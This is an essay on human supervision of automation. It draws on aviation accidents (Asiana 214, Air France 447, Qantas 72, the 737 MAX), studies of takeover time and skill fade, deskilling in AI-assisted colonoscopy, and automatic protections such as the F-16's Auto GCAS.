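An alert pilot with good checking habits can still misunderstand what the automation is doing. Most autopilots have many modes, which are settings that determine what the automation does and what effect an input has. In 1995, Nadine Sarter and David Woods described how pilots lose track of these modes in a paper titled "How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?" A pilot may give an order that would be right in a different mode. The automation may also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, and leave the pilot with an outdated idea of what it will do next.

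In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, probably after its crew made the first kind of mistake. One dial set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew most likely wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have meant descending at about 800 feet per minute. In the other mode, nearly the same digits on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

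Airliners show their current modes as short labels on the flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main display. NASA researcher Barshi thinks that the crew's failure to notice a mode helped cause the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983 (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). The aircraft probably stayed in heading mode when its crew expected it to follow the planned route, and it strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. Barshi calls such automation "strong, silent, and wrong", a description borrowed from Woods and Sidney Dekker.

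### Asiana 214, second by second

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it was experienced but had only 33.5 hours of airline flying in the 777. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role, and a third pilot watched from behind. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service. After air traffic control asked the crew to keep their speed up, the aircraft ended up too high.

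The captain selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel, which was 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so it added power and began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control the speed.

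Most of the table below comes from the official timeline, as reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. AIN's *Asiana 214* puts the low-speed alert about 11 seconds before the crash, and the countdown uses the time of impact this implies.

| Seconds before impact | Speed in knots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | about 170 | The captain selects flight level change, and the aircraft starts to climb |
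| 77 | 165 to 169 | The levers reach idle, and the automatic throttle changes to HOLD |
| 72 | 165 | The captain sets a target speed of 137 |
| 55 | 151 | The aircraft passes 1,000 feet, still too high |
| 35 | 137 | It passes 500 feet at exactly the target speed, with the engines idling |
| 27 | 132 | The speed drops below the minimum reference speed for landing |
| 19 | 122 | Four red lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
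| 17 | below 122 | The instructor says "it's low", and the captain agrees |
| 11 | 114 | The low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | below 114 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 4 | 103 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |

The tail struck a seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the captain believed the automatic throttle was "always working" and would hold 137 knots. For about 40 seconds, the aircraft's behavior was consistent with that belief. It was flying faster than the target, so a throttle that was controlling the speed would also have kept the engines near idle. The HOLD label on the annunciator was the only sign that the throttle was not controlling the speed, and none of the three pilots noticed it. The captain had not called out his change of mode, and the instructor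 was probably busy with the flaps.

At 500 feet the speed looked exactly right, but it was falling by about a knot every second, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the approach. Instead, the captain saw that the aircraft was getting low and raised the nose, which slowed it further.

The instructor moved the levers within about four seconds of the alert. That was reasonably quick, but 28 seconds had passed since the speed fell through its target. Jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle, and by then there was not enough time left.

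The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of the speed. But the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) also criticises the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing and Asiana explained it. For example, the automatic throttle would have resumed controlling the speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time, but the captain turned his off while the instructor's stayed on. Other Asiana pilots misunderstood the system in similar ways, so replacing this captain would not have removed the problem.

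According to the NTSB, fatigue, a heavy workload and reliance on automation also contributed to the crash, so the effect of the mistaken belief can't be separated from theirs. But the crash shows how long such a belief can last when the aircraft behaves as expected.

### How quickly can people take over?

Researchers have measured reaction times most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest was for drivers given a 60-second countdown.

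Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over from the automation. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The slower first takeover matters for aviation because most pilots who face a particular failure are facing it for the first time.

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites a test in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, about one in twelve would have needed more than seven seconds. Drivers in experiments are commonly given seven seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels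 233 metres. The drivers in this test were under little time pressure, so some would presumably respond faster in an emergency.

People also need time to regain control after they first move the controls. Liang and colleagues calculate that the time allowances recommended in several studies exceeded drivers' reaction times by an average of six seconds. Drivers need that margin to understand the situation and finish the manoeuvre. The Asiana crew had about seven seconds left after pushing the levers, which would have been generous in a car but was too little for a large jet with idling engines.

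Other failures in the air leave pilots far more time, or almost none. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes after their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, but they did not regain control. In the research Harrier, a software error would have left the safety pilot too little time to react, so a second computer had the job of disconnecting the system. A person is a useful backup only when a failure develops slowly enough and something draws attention to it early.

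### What helps people notice?

The 777 showed its change to HOLD in a small label that pilots had to look for. Sound is harder to miss. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a spoken or other audible request than to a purely visual one, though few driving studies had compared them. But an airliner changes modes many times in a flight, and pilots would soon ignore a chime for every change.

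An alert for the dangerous result would be more useful. The 777's low-speed alert was meant to prevent stalls in cruise, where a crew has thousands of feet to recover. The NTSB called for one that also accounts for height and how long the engines take to respond. Such an alert could have sounded soon after the aircraft passed 500 feet, and it would have worked whatever the captain believed about the throttle.

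Barshi recommends that automation also show which change is coming next and when the conditions for it are missing. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that such displays helped people supervise automated components, but an experiment with automation that carried out whole procedures did not reproduce the benefit. A better display may therefore not be enough to make highly independent automation easy to supervise.

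Giving the monitor something to do can help, but the choice of task matters. In the 1993 complacency experiments, the extra tasks drew attention away from the automation. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues had participants do the automated task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation took over again, these participants caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never done the task themselves. Calling out each mode change works similarly, because the pilot has to read the label first. Callouts take almost no effort, but they depend on crews making them even when busy, and the Asiana crew did not.

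Supervisors can also practise on deliberate failures. Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon on their X-ray screens, so software inserts images of fake ones and then tells the screener they were fake. This practice is useful because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did.

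Experiencing an automation failure seems to prepare people better than being warned about one. In 2008, Elin Bahner and two colleagues trained people to use an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could. The faster second takeovers in cars also suggest that experience helps. Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts, and airline pilots may go six months between simulator sessions.

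It also matters which failures pilots practise. Practising with a broken automatic throttle would not have corrected the Asiana captain's belief that the throttle would maintain his speed, because his throttle worked as Boeing had designed it. He needed to select flight level change in a simulator, pull the thrust levers back and watch the speed fall below the target.

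## Do supervisors lose the skills they need in an emergency?

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to take over, perhaps after months without doing the job by hand. This worry is central to Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, the paper that started the Hacker News discussion. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Her argument has five premises:

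1. Designers think operators are unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
2. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
3. Operators stop practising control of the process, because the machine now does it.
4. Skills fade without practice.
5. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than routine control did.

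If all five are true, operators are least prepared when they most need to be. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

All five premises are empirical, and each can be false in a particular case. Designers can deliberately choose which tasks to leave to people, as Parasuraman and colleagues later urged. Supervisors lose practice only if their employers allow it. A pilot, for example, can switch the autopilot off on a quiet day. Some takeovers are also easy, such as shutting down a pump.

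The claim that skills fade needs the most evidence, and Bainbridge gave little. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while beginners overshot and made it oscillate. She assumed that an out-of-practice expert would perform like a beginner, which those studies hadn't tested.

She also described a problem that practice can't solve. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that knowledge, however skilled they are.

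### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a control law without stall protection.

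The aircraft was still flying normally. The new control law would have kept it nearly level without any forward or backward movement of the stick, so the co-pilot who was flying needed only gentle corrections to stop it rolling. Instead, the co-pilot moved the stick almost from one side to the other and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 in the cruise.

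The aircraft lost speed as it climbed 3,000 feet. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft flying at 240 metres per second slows by about 40 metres per second in such a climb. At the same angle to the air, its wings then produce roughly 30 per cent less lift, and the thinner air reduces lift further.

The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot set full thrust and kept pulling back. When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

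Neither co-pilot ever mentioned a stall, and the aircraft's design made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers treated the readings that triggered it as invalid. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot at the controls responded by pulling back, which silenced it. Steering guidance had also reappeared on the displays and at times indicated that the nose should go up.

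The accident supports Bainbridge's claim that taking over can be harder than routine work, but it is weaker evidence that skills fade. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so that skill could not have faded. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, but they knew the warning was coming. In the six months before the accident, both had also practised responding to a loss of airspeed readings, but without the string of fault messages that appeared over the Atlantic.

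Their daily work didn't fill the gap. In six months, the co-pilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Even at five minutes of hand flying each time, he would have had less than three hours of practice, all at low altitude. Bainbridge had also warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

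Other crews survived the same kind of failure. The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and that many doubted the stall warning. Some prioritized holding the nose angle and thrust steady. The most valuable skill was therefore the fairly simple one of keeping a level aircraft level while working out what had failed. One accident can't show how much extra training would have helped two surprised pilots do that.

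### What do pilots forget?

In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The participants kept most of their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Airline pilots keep flying but leave much of the work to computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to see whether they showed the same pattern. The pilots flew some parts with the autopilot, some by hand with steering guidance, and some by hand using only the basic instruments.

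The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 with either kind of hand-flying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble keeping to the right speed during a missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. When they navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer, only 1 of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum height. They could still tune the beacons, but often failed to work out where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

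The researchers also blocked the airspeed system, which allows a comparison with Air France 447. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. Half of the pilots triggered it at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, unlike the Air France co-pilot, but only five added thrust. Pilots in a simulator expect failures, so they were probably less startled than the Air France crew.

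Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. But with only 16 pilots, the study can't show whether daydreaming erodes skill or whether less skilled pilots daydream more.

The study tested each pilot only once, so it doesn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots had nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average, more than a quarter of it in aircraft without a flight computer. Younger pilots may never have learned to fly by hand as well as they did. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying applies only to people who first mastered it.

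### Advice to fly by hand

In January 2013, after finding more handling errors in flight data, the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA still had no adequate way to assess pilots' manual skills. In 2022, the FAA repeated this advice to airlines in a longer circular, which treats hand-flying, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of one job.

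Pilots can follow this advice and still not practise the skills they most need. In the survey by Casner and colleagues, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also switched off the steering guidance. Pilots who leave the guidance on practise little more than moving the controls. None of the 16 practised navigating by beacons alone.

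Pilots also get few chances on airliners to practise in the conditions that Air France 447 met. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners are usually separated vertically by only 1,000 feet, and the rules normally require an automatic system to hold their altitude. The 2013 alert therefore suggested practising outside this airspace. Pilots need a simulator to practise high-altitude handling. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed.

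### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

People now raise the same worry about programmers and doctors who work with AI. The data on colonoscopies are unusually good, because clinics record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A higher detection rate means fewer cancers later. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after, or about one patient fewer in every 17.

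The drop is large, but AI may not be the only cause. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urging caution for this reason. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

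The patients may have changed too. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit, because the doctors' unaided work had already got worse. A simpler possibility is that there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period.

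*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
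| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out a loss among the experienced doctors, whose results are compatible with a true fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

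The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. In that case, the Polish doctors would have become less attentive without losing their skill, and extra training would help them little.

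A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill after AI use in only one medical study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study as reassuring because doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline. But doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but it does not yet establish that AI erodes their skill.

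### The children of the magenta

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali in Colombia when the controller offered its crew a more direct route to a different runway. The crew accepted and hurriedly reprogrammed the flight computer. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it and left its safe route through a valley. By the time the crew turned back, mountains were in the way. The aircraft crashed, killing 159 people.

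Warren Vanderburgh, a captain who trained pilots at American Airlines, addressed this kind of accident in a 1997 lecture called "Children of the Magenta". Many cockpit displays draw the computer's route in magenta, and the "children" are pilots who have come to depend on that route. Vanderburgh described three levels of automation: flying by hand, giving the autopilot a heading and height, and having the aircraft follow a programmed route. He told pilots to drop to a lower level when their workload rises, instead of trying to solve the problem by programming the computer.

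This advice makes sense because a change of route adds the work of programming, although the autopilot still saves the work of flying. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. A pilot who turns the heading knob avoids most of the programming and still has the autopilot to fly the turn. Dropping one level is therefore often better than dropping two, unless the aircraft has to turn at once to avoid a collision.

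Pilots also have to understand the level of automation they drop to. At San Francisco, the Asiana captain switched off his autopilot and wrongly assumed that the automatic throttle would still hold his speed. The 747 pilots also had some trouble when they flew by hand with the automatic throttle on. During the arrival, they missed 23 per cent of their assigned speeds this way, compared with 8 per cent under full automation. The difference was not statistically significant, but Casner and colleagues thought it might reflect a poor understanding of the throttle.

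Vanderburgh's advice couldn't have helped the Air France crew, because their aircraft had already switched to the lowest level of automation without their input. The advice applies when pilots can choose how much automation to use, and it requires them to stay competent at each level.

### When is a manual skill worth keeping?

Some failures make manual skill useless. No amount of practice would let a pilot hover an F-35B after all its flight computers failed, because people can't correct such an unstable aircraft quickly enough. Bainbridge accepted that the response has to be automatic when a dangerous failure develops within a few seconds. She added that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

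Practice also takes time from other training, which is why the US Navy stopped teaching most student fighter pilots to land on carriers with the older technique. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, and one of them has a failure that requires a certain skill. If practice raises the chance of surviving that failure from 90 to 99 per cent, it prevents one crash about every 11 years. If each of the airline's 10,000 pilots practises for two hours a year, preventing that crash takes about 220,000 hours. With 150 people aboard, this is about 1,500 hours per life saved, which is probably worthwhile. But if a backup computer makes the failure a hundred times rarer, saving each life takes about 150,000 hours, and the pilots could almost certainly use that time better.

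These numbers are invented, and airlines rarely know the real ones. Before Air France 447, the airline, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes. The BEA found that they thought the risk was under control, partly because a procedure existed, and that they had not noticed how often crews failed to use it. An organisation that relies on a person as the backup should therefore check whether people perform as it expects. If it drops a skill, it should be able to show that some other backup works.

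The table applies these tests to four skills.

| Skill | Can a person use it after the failure? | Does it fade? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an airliner level without airspeed readings | Yes, there are minutes to act | Handling lasts fairly well, but diagnosis may not | Practise at cruising height in a simulator |
| Keeping track of position without the flight computer | Yes | Probably quickly | Practise often, using cheap simulators |
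| Hovering an F-35B without any flight computers | No | Irrelevant | Don't teach it, and spend the money on backup computers |
| Finding adenomas without AI | Yes | Uncertain | Record unaided results and act if they fall |

The evidence gives pilots more reason to practise the thinking that goes with hand-flying than hand-flying itself, though hand-flying gets the most attention. Practising the thinking can also be cheaper. Bainbridge notes that a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one.

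But the failures pilots practise have to vary. The 747 pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when their instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults. Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has imagined, but they can choose one the pilot doesn't expect. Bainbridge recommended using unexpected faults to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

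Supervisors can get some practice while they supervise. An airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose each thousand feet, so a crew at 35,000 feet should expect to start descending roughly 105 nautical miles from an airport at sea level. Pilots who do this calculation before looking at the computer's answer practise their judgement and may also catch a mistake in the flight plan.

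## Who should have the final say, the pilot or the machine?

Practice helps in an emergency only if the aircraft still responds to the pilot's commands, and designers have sometimes decided that it shouldn't. Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, disagreed about this when they adopted fly-by-wire controls.

In normal operation, an Airbus pilot cannot exceed certain limits. Holding the sidestick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees at most. Pulling it fully back brings the wings close to a stall but not into one, and never loads the airframe beyond 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pulling or turning harder. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, call these two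 approaches hard and soft protection. Their examples come from cars, where soft protection might stiffen the steering wheel against an unsafe lane change.

Hard limits are most useful when a pilot has to react violently. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and pulling too hard stalls the aircraft.

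Soft limits are better when damaging the aircraft is the lesser danger. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, tearing off parts of the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. An Airbus would have limited them to half that load, but its bank limit might also have stopped the roll that began the dive, so the case supports both hard and soft limits. The A320 and the conventionally controlled 737 have similar accident rates, so those don't settle the argument either.

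### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

An aircraft's wings produce more lift as their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, increases, until the air stops following their upper surface and they stall. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle by turning to line up with the airflow. If the flight computers of an Airbus A330 calculate that the angle has passed a set threshold, they lower the nose, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

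A false angle-of-attack reading could therefore push the nose down for no reason, so the A330 has three vanes, each with its own data unit. For most measurements, the software uses the middle of three readings, which discards a single wild value. Angle of attack needed another method, because one vane is on the left of the fuselage and two are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can give matching but wrong readings, so the software averaged the left reading with one from the right and used the third as a check.

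When either of the two readings it averaged strayed too far from the middle of the three, the software ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, the software rejected its source for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, it accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one data unit began sending false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), a spike lasting less than a second started the flight computers' 1.2-second wait, and another spike was present when the wait ended. The left angle-of-attack reading was then 50.6 degrees and the right one 2.3, averaging about 26. The computers responded as if the aircraft were stalling and moved the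 elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

The captain pulled back immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds the stick had no effect on the nose. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, more gently, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

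A soft limit would have let the captain pull against the false command. But it might not have prevented many of the injuries, because the first command lasted less than two seconds and even a quick pilot needs part of that time to react.

The designers had also limited the damage such a mistake could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the software would have rejected the faulty source by then. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister, the A340. The certification rules allowed a failure this severe if it occurred less than once in 10 million hours. One event is too few to calculate a reliable rate, but the flaw was evidently very rare. Airbus rewrote the software to remove it.

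Three vanes offer less protection if two fail in the same way. Airbus considered such a failure extremely improbable when it designed the A330. In 2014, two vanes on a Lufthansa A321, a smaller Airbus, froze at similar angles over northern Spain. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

### The system that 737 MAX pilots didn't know about

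The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, kept the older 737's conventional controls but had larger engines that tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface to which the elevators are attached.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Its original version used one of the aircraft's two vanes, alternating between flights. If that vane showed too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

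In principle, 737 MAX pilots could overrule MCAS, but when an angle-of-attack vane was stuck at a high reading, they had to do so again every few seconds. On older 737s, pulling the control column back stops automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. It did not stop MCAS, because Boeing needed MCAS to work while the pilot was pulling.

The table compares the three flights on which a faulty vane is known to have triggered MCAS. It draws on the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which relied on preliminary accident reports.

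| Flight | Left vane read higher than the right by | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered several commands, then cut the power to the stabiliser motor | Landed in Jakarta |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 commands, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Partly countered the first command, cut the power and apparently restored it | Crashed, killing 157 |

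The first two flights used the same aircraft. On the first, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut the power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again. This stopped MCAS, which he didn't know existed because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and pilot training. He reported that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, had been running the wrong way. His report didn't mention the cut-out switches, so the next crew didn't learn from it that cutting the power had worked.

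Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the danger "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but according to the NTSB, it did not simulate a faulty vane. On the real flights, the vane's bad readings also set off the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and made the airspeeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The crews were already dealing with these alarms when the stabiliser began to move.

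The assumed reaction time was three seconds, in line with FAA guidance, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to react. A Boeing test pilot had taken ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test, and Boeing didn't report this to the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

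MCAS moves the stabiliser a quarter of a degree per second, so a full command of 2.5 degrees takes ten seconds. The crew of Lion Air 610 had set the stabiliser to 6.6 before take-off, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Two full commands that the pilots did not counter would move it down to 1.6. The South China Morning Post reports that Boeing and the investigators ran a simulator test after the crash and found that two such commands made the control column too heavy to move.

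Boeing had therefore made pilots the backup for MCAS while withholding the information they needed to supervise it. They couldn't monitor the system or learn from its behaviour, and they had to diagnose its failures from their effects. Air France 447's crew also struggled to diagnose a fault amid a string of alarms, but they knew that their aircraft had an autopilot.

Warning pilots about the danger did not prevent a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions describing the repeated nose-down movements and directing crews to use the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already far enough nose-down that they had to keep pulling on the column, and they reported that they couldn't trim it by hand. They seem to have restored power to the electric trim about half a minute before impact.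 Five seconds after their last electric trim input, MCAS lowered the nose again.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack vanes, act only once each time the angle rises too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it with the column. These changes matter more than whether a limit is nominally hard or soft. The Qantas captain got his controls back within three seconds despite Airbus's hard limits. The MAX pilots lost control even though they could overrule MCAS at any moment.

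### How an F-16 saves an unconscious pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes accept a computer that takes over completely. An F-16 pilot can black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. DefenceTalk cites an Air Force count of 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which F-16s flew into the ground while under control, killing 24 people.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to enter a safety margin above the ground, the system takes control, flies this maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

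Suppose an F-16 is diving at 50 degrees and 652 knots, or 335 metres per second. Ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, the height lost in a 5 g recovery is roughly:

V² × (1 − cos 50°) / (g × (5 − 1)) ≈ 1,000 metres, or about 3,300 feet

Fighter Sweep describes a student who lost control of his aircraft at about 17,000 feet and did not pull up. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft was falling more than 800 feet per second, so a one-second delay would have used up a quarter of the height it needed to recover. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery.

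The engineers had to save such pilots without disturbing those who were diving on purpose. They put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. An attentive pilot usually pulls up before the system needs to act, so most low attacks never trigger it. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. A few of these pilots might have recovered without help, and neither count includes unwanted interventions. Even so, the counts are plausible given the earlier death toll of about two a year, and they are strong evidence that a computer should sometimes act without asking the pilot.

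### When is waiting more dangerous than acting?

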